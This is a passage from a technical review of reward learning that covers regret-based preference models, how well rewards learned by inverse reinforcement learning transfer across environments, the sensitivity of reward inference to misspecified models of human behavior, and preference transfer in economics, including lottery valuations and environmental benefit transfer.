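where $V$ is the value of a state. Take a task that costs 1 per step until the agent reaches its destination. Two steps toward the destination and two steps away both accumulate −2. The steps toward it have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

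The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and taught them to steer a delivery van around a grid. The instructions said that reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, a coin added $1, and a roadblock subtracted $1. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

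Regret predicted these preferences better than accumulated reward did. The average log loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for accumulated reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the observed choice, so the improvement was modest. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in accumulated reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. Their preferences did not follow regret perfectly, which would have been hard because the best route was difficult to find from most positions.

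#### From preferences to policies

Knox and colleagues also learned a reward from the preferences under each assumption, then computed the best policy for each reward. With about 180 preferences or more, both assumptions led to nearly optimal policies. With fewer preferences, the regret assumption led to nearly optimal policies more often.

The accumulated-reward method needed two changes to do this well. As with chat replies, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but here it can reverse the task. If each step has a reward of −1, the agent should reach its destination quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth 1, so the agent should keep driving forever. To prevent this, the researchers fixed the reward after the end of an episode at zero and collected comparisons that included clips ending early. Without those clips, the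 accumulated-reward policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The regret policy scored 0.999.

They then tested transfer to new dynamics directly by trying the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same true reward. With roughly 90 or 360 preferences, the accumulated-reward method failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as the regret method. With roughly 20, 180 or 900 preferences, or all 1,812, the two methods did about equally well. Both had an advantage that most real applications lack, because the true reward was a weighted sum of features the researchers already knew, such as road surfaces and coins. The regret method also needs to know the dynamics to calculate values.

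Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons of every pair of clips are enough to identify the best policies. Comparisons based on accumulated reward aren't always enough, for example when episodes vary in length. However, the proof for regret covers the best policies in the source environment, so it guarantees nothing if the dynamics change.

### When regret is mistaken for reward

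Most developers assume that people judge behavior by accumulated reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people actually judge by regret, the standard method learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. The optimal advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one available in the same state, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one.

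In the source environment, learning advantages instead of rewards is much less harmful than learning values. If an agent treats the exact advantages as rewards, the highest total it can get from any state is 0, and it gets this only by taking a best action every time. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. Learning can even be easier, because the agent doesn't have to look ahead to find the best action. Estimated advantages are less safe, because if the estimate for the best action in some state is slightly above 0, the agent may repeat a loop forever to collect a small reward on each lap.

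Even exact advantages can be the wrong reward in a new environment. The highest possible total is 0 whatever the dynamics, so an agent that treats the source's advantages as rewards will repeat the source's best actions in any environment, and the reward transfers no better than a copied policy. In the game with the key, fetching the key scores 0 and fetching the coin scores −2, so the agent will choose the key even if there is no chest.

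Potential shaping and redistribution don't change advantages. Potential shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and redistribution leaves each action's expected reward unchanged. So if people judge by regret when they make comparisons, Skalse and Abate's impossibility results apply to comparisons as well as demonstrations.

Knox and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in chat models. Developers collect comparisons of replies within longer conversations, then train the policy as if each reply were the end of the conversation. This makes sense if the learned score is an advantage, which already includes a reply's effect on later turns, but seems shortsighted if the score is a reward. On this view, the score contains the annotators' expectations about how conversations continue, and these may be wrong for other users.

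### Learning from several environments

Demonstrations in a second environment can rule out rewards that fit the demonstrations in the first. On the slippery grid, demonstrators with reward A and reward B behave identically, but on a dry floor one goes right and the other goes left. Earlier theorists had shown that demonstrations in two environments identify a reward up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that is undetectable in both.

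That result assumes exact knowledge of the demonstrators' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the condition isn't enough when only a limited sample of the demonstrators' behavior is available. Their example has two states, one good and one bad, and in both training environments the agent's actions have almost no effect on where it goes next. The demonstrators therefore have little reason to prefer one action to another, so the opposite of the true reward fits their behavior almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions do matter, an agent trained on that opposite reward leaves the good state whenever it can.

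They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle $\theta$, which measures how differently the undetectable changes are oriented in the two environments. It is zero if the environments share an undetectable change other than adding a constant. If the experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal according to the learned reward, then in any new environment the resulting policy falls short of the best by at most

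$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $c$ depends on the task and on how the experts' randomness works. An angle of 6° makes the bound about 90 times larger than an angle of 60° does. The bound can be very loose, since for one common model of noisy experts it grows exponentially with how far ahead they plan. The proof also relies on that noise, because an expert who always takes the single best action reveals less about the alternatives.

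Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in only one environment transfers approximately to others that are similar enough. Their theorem assumes a limit on how large rewards can be, so a small difference between environments can cause only a limited distortion. The finding that similarity guarantees nothing applies when there is no such limit. A limit on the potential would likewise have protected the agent choosing between the direct route and the detour.

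In their experiments, two experts moved around a grid, one with wind blowing north and the other with wind blowing east. The researchers varied the chance that the wind would push the agent an extra cell from 1% to 100%. Stronger wind made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then worked better in two new ones, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged controls.

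#### Choosing where to watch the expert

Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so it helps to collect them in the environments that reveal most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learning algorithm choose the environment for each new demonstration. The algorithm first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

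One test used sets of 100 randomly generated mazes with rewards at three goals. A version of the algorithm that skipped the initial round did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all reachable cells have the same reward.

In another test, Villin and colleagues trained the algorithms on 100 demonstrations in sets of ten artificial environments, then measured the worst loss of reward across 1,000 new environments. The environments differed from one another about equally in some training sets and unevenly in others.

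| Method | Worst loss × 100, even differences | Worst loss × 100, uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial round | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when the differences were uneven, because some environments then revealed much more than others. When the differences were even, using several environments mattered far more than choosing them carefully. The bottom two rows show that, with demonstrations from a single environment, copying the policy transferred better than learning a reward, contrary to the old hope that rewards would transfer better than policies.

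The theory behind the method shows that the loss falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In a new environment there may also be an error that no number of demonstrations can remove, caused by parts of the reward that matter there but that none of the training environments reveal. All the tests used small simulated environments with rewards that were weighted sums of known features, so it isn't yet known how well the method works with neural networks or human experts.

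#### Comparisons from several environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, prove their guarantees for demonstrations. Comparisons from several environments could help in the same way, but only with a suitable model of how people judge. In the version of the game without a chest, people who know that the key is useless choose the coin 73% of the time. In an equal mix of comparisons from both versions, people choose the key 57% of the time. A standard reward model trained on this mix therefore still scores the key 0.3 points above the coin, and wrongly prefers the key wherever there is no chest.

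A model that includes what happens after each clip can explain both sets of choices. With a chest, the key's reward plus the chest's reward is 2 more than the coin's. Without a chest, the key's reward is 1 less than the coin's. The chest is therefore worth 3, and taking the key is worth more than taking the coin only when there is a chest to open. This calculation requires information about which version of the game each comparison came from and what a key does in that version.

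## Can a slightly wrong model of human choice produce a badly wrong reward?

Inferring the chest's value from people's choices between coin and key requires a correct model of how people judge clips. No model of human behavior is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right one leads to a nearly right reward. Two groups have proved theorems about this and drawn opposite lessons. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, expect learned rewards to improve as models of people improve. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can make the learned reward badly wrong.

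Both papers are about learning rewards from demonstrations. A behavior model gives the probability that a person with a given reward will take each action, and the learning algorithm picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. The usual model is noisy rationality, in which people choose better actions more often. With two actions, this model is the same logistic formula as Bradley-Terry.

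### A demonstrator designed to mislead

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a behavior model by its divergence from real behavior, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's real probability to its predicted probability. If someone picks one of two options 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.02. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$ and measure its error by the squared distance between the learned parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$.

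Their first theorem is about tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. It shows that for any dataset, any assumed model and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a demonstrator who stays within that limit in every state and for every possible reward, and for whom the recorded actions are the likeliest ones. Yet the squared error between this demonstrator's true reward and the learned one is more than half the largest possible.

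In a version of their example, actions run from 0 to 1. A person with $\theta$ near 0 tends to prefer low actions, and a person with $\theta$ near 1 prefers high ones. The dataset contains one action, 0.99, so the algorithm infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But suppose that people with $\theta$ near 0 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick an action in a window around 0.99 that is a trillionth wide. They would pick an action in that window about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence would be about 0.01. A narrower window would make the divergence even smaller.

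Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. The proof starts with a dataset and then constructs a demonstrator to fit it. If the same demonstrator acted another 1,000 times, almost all the new actions would fall outside the window, and the estimate would move toward the truth.

### When a nearly right model is good enough

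The second theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Write $f(\theta)$ for the log probability that a person with reward parameters $\theta$ takes a given action in a given state. There must be a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every state and action and any two parameter values $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$f(\theta_2) \;\le\; f(\theta_1) + \nabla f(\theta_1)\cdot(\theta_2-\theta_1) - \frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert^2 .$$

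In other words, a graph of an action's log probability against the reward parameter must bend downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Such a graph has at most one peak, so if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again.

Hong and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. In a 3-by-3 grid, going up from the center is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up falls and then rises as $\theta$ increases, so a person who goes up could have either a low or a high $\theta$. The condition also weakens when behavior barely responds to the reward. In a logistic choice between two options, the curvature is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.01 when people choose one option 99% of the time.

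Under this condition, the expected squared error is at most $2/c$ times the average divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the real behavior, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model, and the average is over the states the demonstrator visits. With $c = 0.5$ and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.08, so the typical error is at most 0.28. Halving the bound on the typical error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter of its value.

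The bound follows from a short argument when data is unlimited. At the true parameters, the assumed model's average loss equals the lowest loss any model could achieve plus the divergence. The fitted parameters can't have a loss below that minimum, so their loss is lower than that of the true parameters by at most the divergence. If the true parameters are a distance $d$ from the fitted ones, log-concavity implies that their loss is higher by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$. Therefore $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ is at most the divergence. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the real behavior and the assumed model, but this argument requires it only for the assumed model, where a developer can check it.

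They also bound the divergence for two common human errors, misjudging the dynamics and being too short-sighted. For the first, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount rate and $\Delta_P$ measures how far the person's beliefs about the dynamics are from the assumed ones. The bound grows only in proportion to the mistake, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount rate of 0.98, as in the gridworld experiments below, it is 100,000 times $\Delta_P$.

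### Experiments with simulated and real mistakes

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the second theorem's prediction holds for natural mistakes. In each test, they gave the algorithm everything about the reward except one number.

| Task | Unknown number | Demonstrators' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Three 8-by-4 gridworlds | Value of the goal (64 candidates from 1 to 4) | Underestimating the chance of slipping, or being short-sighted |
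| Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game | Position of the landing pad (32 candidates from 0 to 1) | Misjudging engine power, or not having finished learning the game |
| Lunar Lander with simpler controls | Position of the landing pad | Those of ten human players |

In the gridworlds, the goal was worth 3 and a waypoint was worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time, which made it risky to pass the lava on the way to the goal. Demonstrators who underestimated this risk headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer, while short-sighted ones strongly preferred the waypoint. The researchers calculated the demonstrators' behavior exactly, so there was no sampling error. For Lunar Lander, they used ten datasets of 10,000 observations for each setting. In both tasks, the error in the reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

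For the human test, the researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play of the ten people, who tended to neglect gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the assumed model in stages from near-perfect play to this imitation. The reward error shrank as the assumed model got closer to the imitation, and a small divergence never came with a very large error.

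These results are good evidence that ordinary mistakes needn't be disastrous when only one number is unknown. They are weaker evidence about reward models with many parameters, which can be wrong in many more ways. The human test also moved the assumed model straight toward the truth, but a developer who fixes one mistake in a behavior model may introduce another.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

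Skalse and Abate object to three parts of this analysis. First, Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the behavior best, which is false in most real cases. Second, they rely on log-concavity without establishing whether it usually holds. Third, they compare rewards by the distance between their parameters, which can be large for two rewards that rank all policies the same way and tiny for two that rank them in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged the first and third as limitations. They measured error in the reward rather than in performance because some environment can always amplify a small difference between two rewards, so they could not bound the error in performance without knowing the target environment.

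Skalse and Abate's alternative is a distance based on how rewards rank policies. It takes three steps:

1. For each reward, consider all the versions that differ from it only by potential shaping or redistribution over next states, the changes that leave the ranking of policies in the source alone. Keep the version with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide that version by its length, so that the scale of the reward doesn't matter.
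3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 exactly when they rank them in opposite orders. For a single choice among three options, the first step subtracts the average reward.

| First reward | Second reward | Ordinary distance | Policy-ranking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 10, 30, 50 | 57 | 0 |
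| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.03 | 1 |

The rewards in the second row rank the three options the same way, but the distance between the rewards isn't zero because they imply different rankings of the middle option against gambles between the worst and best options.

This distance also limits how much true reward an agent can lose by switching to a policy that ranks at least as high as its current one under the learned reward. The loss, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. At least one such switch loses no less than another constant times the distance, so a large loss is always possible when the distance is large.

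### Why very small errors can be costly

Skalse and Abate call an assumed model $\epsilon$-robust to some kind of real behavior if it meets three conditions. Whatever the true reward, every reward that explains the behavior under the assumed model must be within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The same must hold when the assumed model is correct. The assumed model must also be able to explain anything the demonstrators do. If even one pair of rewards violates these conditions, the model is not $\epsilon$-robust.

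Noisy rationality passes this test for mistakes about how noisy people are, because they only rescale the learned reward. It fails when real behavior can differ from the assumed behavior in arbitrary small ways. A model is robust to all such differences only if rewards that are far apart always produce noticeably different behavior, and no continuous behavior model does this. For instance, someone who values one option 0.01 above another chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the learned ranking.

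These people barely prefer either option. Skalse and Abate show that requiring a minimum reward size doesn't rule out such weak preferences, because potential shaping can make a reward large without affecting behavior. Two large rewards can have the same shaping and differ only in a tiny remainder, which has opposite signs in the two rewards. Setting a minimum size for the part that affects behavior would exclude such pairs.

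Mistakes about dynamics can matter even when people have clear preferences. Suppose a gamble has even odds of an outcome worth 50 and an outcome worth −50, but the demonstrator thinks the good outcome has a 51% chance. To this person the gamble seems to be worth

$$0.51 \times 50 - 0.49 \times 50 = 1,$$

which is better than a safe option worth 0.5. An algorithm that assumes the person knows the true odds will learn a reward under which the gamble is better, although it is really worth 0. A policy trained on that reward will choose the worse option every time. If the outcomes were worth 2 and 0 instead, the same mistaken belief would change the gamble's apparent value by only 0.02.

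Skalse and Abate prove that, for almost any sensible behavior model, assuming even slightly wrong dynamics means one cannot guarantee a policy-ranking distance below 0.5 between the learned and true rewards. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two rewards after standardization. The same is true of assuming a slightly wrong discount rate, unless actions don't affect what happens next. Economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an algorithm is unlikely to have exactly the right rate. Skalse and Abate therefore recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and examining the rewards it produces.

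### Worst cases and typical cases

Much of the disagreement is about which cases to consider. Skalse and Abate describe their definition as worst-case and suggest a version limited to likely rewards. Hong and colleagues' bound is an average over datasets for one true reward, and they dismiss their worst case as contrived.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Potential shaping doesn't change behavior, so it leaves an action's log probability unchanged and $c$ is zero. Strong log-concavity therefore excludes the rewards that Skalse and Abate use to prove their result about discount rates. Their result about dynamics also requires that there be no limit on the size of rewards. Hong and colleagues' bound for mistaken beliefs is proportional to the largest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing without such a limit.

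A large neural network used as a reward model seems closer to the unrestricted rewards in Skalse and Abate's proofs than to the one-number rewards in Hong and colleagues' experiments, although the proofs don't show that training would produce one of the bad rewards. Experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite in a longer paper, partly support both sides. Wrong behavior models could cause large errors in the reward, but reducing the misspecification reduced those errors.

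In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a behavior model by training a network to predict rewards directly from behavior, using tasks whose rewards are already known. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when those demonstrations were very poor. However, the method's guarantee holds only if people behave the same way in training and in use, so a change of people or circumstances could still cause errors.

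### The same problem with comparisons

The short argument for Hong and colleagues' bound also applies to comparisons. For a Bradley-Terry model that scores weighted features, $c$ depends on how one-sided people's choices are and how well the comparisons cover each direction in weight space. In a poorly covered direction, $c$ is small, so even a tiny average error in the choice model can make the learned reward badly wrong.

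In the earlier example, 98% of comparisons set a long accurate answer against a short wrong one, and 2% set a short accurate answer against a long wrong one. People care only about accuracy, so the true weights on accuracy and length are 1 and 0. But in the rare pairs they sometimes mistake length for accuracy, and choose the accurate answer 50% of the time instead of 73%. The Bradley-Terry model with the true weights is exactly right for 98% of the data, and its average divergence is only 0.0024, but the fitted weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, the same average divergence would mean that people made a much smaller mistake, choosing the accurate answer 69% of the time instead of 73% in pairs where it is the short one. The fitted weights would then be about 0.9 and 0.1.

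Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study learning from comparisons of behavior when part of the situation is hidden, such as a user's goals in a conversation. Their algorithm estimates the hidden part with a learned model of the dynamics, which may be wrong. They prove that the error in the reward has one component that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, one caused by errors in the dynamics model, and one from a technical adjustment for poorly covered directions. More comparisons don't remove the error caused by the dynamics model, but it stays small if that model is nearly right and the influence of past states fades quickly enough.

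This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about dynamics, because Zolnouri and Cayci limit the size of rewards and give little weight to errors in directions that the comparisons hardly cover. They also assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) drops that assumption. It lets a share $\gamma$ of each choice probability be arbitrary (here $\gamma$ is not a discount rate). With randomly chosen pairs of $n$ responses, any $\gamma$ above zero raises the number of comparisons needed from the order of $n\log n$ to the order of $n^2$. For 1,000 responses, ignoring other factors, the number rises from about 7,000 to a million. The full formula is $n^2/\gamma^2$, which grows as the misspecification gets smaller, so it seems to reflect how many comparisons it takes to learn the deviations from Bradley-Terry, not how much harm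 comes from ignoring them.

The paper estimates $\gamma$ at about 0.08 from a moderate level of agreement between annotators. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will often disagree, so disagreement alone isn't evidence of misspecification. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, for example, noise that exactly followed the Bradley-Terry formula reversed about a third of the labels.

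## Do structured models of preference transfer better than flexible ones?

Restricting the form of a reward rules out many of the wrong rewards that would otherwise fit the data. Economists have used restricted models of preference for decades, often to predict choices in new places. In 1974, for example, Daniel McFadden forecast demand for BART, a new rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area. He is known for the logit model of choice, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options.

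Andrews and colleagues devised their measures of transfer error to compare economic models with flexible machine-learning methods. The economic models were slightly less accurate on the people they were fitted to, but much less likely to fail badly on others.

### Predicting what a lottery is worth

The experiment used certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that a person considers as good as a lottery. Someone might value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, for instance. The data came from 44 groups of experimental subjects, called pools, each of which supplied between 72 and 8,906 valuations. Four methods predicted the valuations from a lottery's two prizes and their probabilities:

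- Expected utility theory weights the utility of each prize by its probability. One fitted number sets how quickly extra money loses its value.
- Cumulative prospect theory also lets people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. It has four fitted numbers.
- A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions and predicts the average valuation in each group.
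- Kernel regression bases its prediction mainly on the valuations of similar lotteries.

When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the methods within the same pool, each flexible method beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. The margins were small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

They then fitted each method to one pool and tested it on another, for every possible pair of pools. The table shows the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. Transfer error is in dollars. The other two columns show transfer error divided by the error of a model fitted to the target pool, using the best of all the methods in one column and the same method in the other.

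| Method | Transfer error | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.6–16.4 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 2.5–16.0 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.7–31.4 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.8–33.6 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

The methods differed much more in the hardest transfers than in the easiest, where they did about equally well. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, though rarely by much, but in the worst pair its error was almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's. The two economic models show a milder version of the same trade-off. Expected utility was less accurate than prospect theory within pools, but its normalized error had a lower 95th percentile.

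### How the forecast intervals work

The percentiles in the table also serve as a forecast for a pool that nobody has tested. With 44 pools, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose one for fitting and another for testing. A 45th pool would raise the number to 45 × 44 = 1,980. If all the pools are independent draws from the same distribution, the new one is no more likely than the others to produce large errors, so its transfer error is like a random draw from the 1,980. At least 95% of the 1,892 known errors are at or below their 95th percentile. Even if every error involving the new pool were above that level, the chance of drawing an error at or below it would be at least

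$$0.95 \times \frac{1892}{1980} \approx 0.908.$$

The same reasoning applies to the 5th percentile. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 9.2% on each side, and the interval covers the new error at least 81% of the time. In general, with $n$ pools, $r$ of them used for fitting, the new error is at or below the known errors' quantile $\tau$ with probability at least

$$\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}.$$

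More pools would make the percentiles more precise, but the interval would still have some width because it describes a single new transfer, and transfers vary in difficulty.

The formula works for any model and any measure of error, so a developer can use it to decide how many datasets to test a reward model on. With three helpfulness datasets, the number Le and colleagues had, the developer can be only 50% sure that a model fitted to one of them will do no worse on a fourth than the worst result so far. To be 90% sure, the developer needs 19 datasets.

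The guarantee depends on the new pool coming from the same distribution as the others. Of the 44 pools, 30 came from one study, so they may not have been independent. Treating each of the 14 source papers as one domain gave a similar pattern, though the guaranteed coverage fell to 65%. Andrews and colleagues also calculated how high each method's upper limit could go if the new pool came from a different distribution. Prospect theory's worst case was no higher than the random forest's, however different they allowed the new distribution to be.

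### New people or new lotteries

The study that supplied 30 of the pools covered 30 countries. People in 29 of them valued the same 27 lotteries, and people in the other valued 23 of those. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with these pools alone, the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. The methods still differed somewhat on the two ratios, but less than before.

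People's judgments differed across these countries, but the lotteries were almost the same. Prospect theory fitted to one country can't predict that people in another are more cautious, so its structure doesn't help. In the full set of pools, the lotteries differed too, so the methods had to extrapolate.

A lookup table that records the average valuation of each lottery is an extreme case of a flexible model. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, uses one to estimate the best accuracy any model could achieve. With enough data, no method can better predict the same people's valuations of those lotteries, but the table contains no information about other lotteries.

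Andrews and colleagues give an example with three pools. In the first, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this with a utility of $z^{0.576}$ for a prize of $z$ dollars, because

$$0.5 \times 10^{0.576} \approx 3^{0.576}.$$

In the first pool, people value a lottery at $3. Expected utility can fit this, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. In the second pool, people value the same lottery at $4, so both models are wrong by $1. In the third, people value a different lottery, which pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, at $11. The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the lottery's smallest prize, while expected utility predicts about $10.90.

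To check this explanation, the researchers tried to predict the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's from the lotteries alone, without any information about how people valued them. The squared error of these predictions was about 70% lower than that of a constant prediction, though they should have been poor if changes in judgment caused the gap. The most useful single predictor was whether the larger prize varied at all in the source pool. The predicted ratio was 5.47 for models fitted to the three pools where it didn't vary, and 1.43 for the rest.

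Much of the flexible methods' disadvantage came from narrow source data. Fitting on three pools instead of one made the random forest's errors considerably less variable, although prospect theory still transferred better. Prospect theory's inventors had designed it to explain choices between lotteries much like these, an advantage that few models of preference share.

### Moving values between places

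Environmental economists routinely transfer preferences. U.S. federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations but rarely have time to survey people about every affected river or wetland, so they use benefit transfer, which applies estimates from places already studied. Boyle, Kuminoff and colleagues, in *The Benefit-Transfer Challenges*, distinguish two kinds. A value transfer applies a single number to the new site, such as the average amount households would pay for cleaner water. A function transfer applies a formula that calculates the amount from the characteristics of the new site and its residents.

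The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a handbook for governments, gives an example of such a formula:

$$\text{willingness to pay} = 3 + 0.5\,(\text{income}) - 0.3\,(\text{age}) + 2.2\,(\text{education}).$$

Suppose income is in thousands of dollars and education in years. At the studied site, the average resident earns $40,000, is 40 years old and has 12 years of education, so the formula gives $37.40. If residents of the new site are 60 on average but otherwise similar, a value transfer still gives $37.40, while a function transfer gives $31.40. The function transfer adjusts for differences between the residents, but it assumes that age affects willingness to pay in the same way at both sites.

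#### Measured errors

Researchers test benefit transfer by running original studies at several sites, treating each site in turn as the target, and comparing the transferred value with the value measured there. Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, analyzed 1,071 errors from 31 such studies. The median absolute error was 39%, and function transfers had smaller errors than value transfers. Rosenberger and Stanley (2006), in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*, describe errors ranging from a few percentage points to 100% or more.

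Some of this error comes from the value measured at the target, which is also an estimate. Boyle and colleagues cite a 1986 assessment that surveys of willingness to pay were accurate to within about 50%, though methods have improved since.

Function transfers don't always produce smaller errors. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Practical tools for value transfer in Denmark* lists the range of errors in several tests, including five that used both methods.

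| What people valued | Error of value transfer | Error of function transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Recreation | 4–39% | 1–18% |
| Water recreation | 4–34% | 1–75% |
| Water quality | 25–45% | 18–41% |
| White-water rafting | 36–56% | 87–210% |
| Bird-watching | 35–69% | 2–35% |

The function transfer had a smaller maximum error than the value transfer in three tests and a larger one in two. For rafting, its best result was worse than the value transfer's worst.

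The form of the function also matters. In a 1995 test on recreation, a function fitted by nonlinear least squares had errors of 1–475%, while a Heckman model, which corrects for a sample that isn't random, had errors of 1–113%. Combining many studies doesn't necessarily help. In a 1998 test, errors were 2–475% for transferred functions and 3–7,028% for a meta-analysis, which fits one function to the results of many studies. Errors this large are possible because an overestimate has no upper limit, and they are especially likely when the true value is small.

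### Random forests for water quality

*Random Forests for Benefit Transfer* (Johnston and Moeltner, 2024) compared flexible methods with the regressions that agencies normally use for meta-analysis. The data were 188 estimates from 58 studies of what U.S. households would pay for cleaner water, averaging $141. The standard method was a linear regression on the logarithm of willingness to pay per point of improvement in water quality. A locally weighted version gave more weight to estimates from similar situations. A third method, local linear forests, used a random forest to find similar cases and then fit a linear regression to them.

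| Method | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 124% | $250 |
| Locally weighted regression (ten versions) | 69–87% | $138–172 |
| Random forest | 69% | $81 |
| Best local linear forest | 55% | $80 |

These results differ from those of the lottery experiment but don't necessarily contradict them, because the two tests measured different things. For the regressions, Johnston and Moeltner predicted each estimate from data that excluded it. For the forests, they used only the trees built without it. Both procedures leave out single estimates rather than whole studies, and each study supplied about three estimates on average. A model could therefore often learn from other estimates in the same study, which shared its survey methods and had similar respondents. This makes the test closer to the within-pool comparison, where flexible methods also did better.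 Leaving out a whole study at a time would be a better test of transfer.

A fixed formula can extrapolate very badly if it has the wrong shape. In a part of the paper that comes closer to extrapolation, Johnston and Moeltner predicted the value of improving water quality from 41 to 44 on a 100-point scale at hypothetical sites near the edges of the data. The highest prediction was $139 per household for the standard regression, $60 for the random forest and $21 for the best local linear forest. Nobody has measured the true values, but the researchers consider predictions as high as the regression's unrealistic for such a small change. The regression predicts the logarithm of value, so its dollar values grow exponentially as a site's characteristics move further from the average.

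### What carries over to neural reward models

The random forest in the lottery experiment learned about lotteries from only one pool. A neural reward model starts from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, which may help it relate unfamiliar prompts to familiar ones. So its flexibility alone is not a reason to expect it to transfer as badly as the random forest did.

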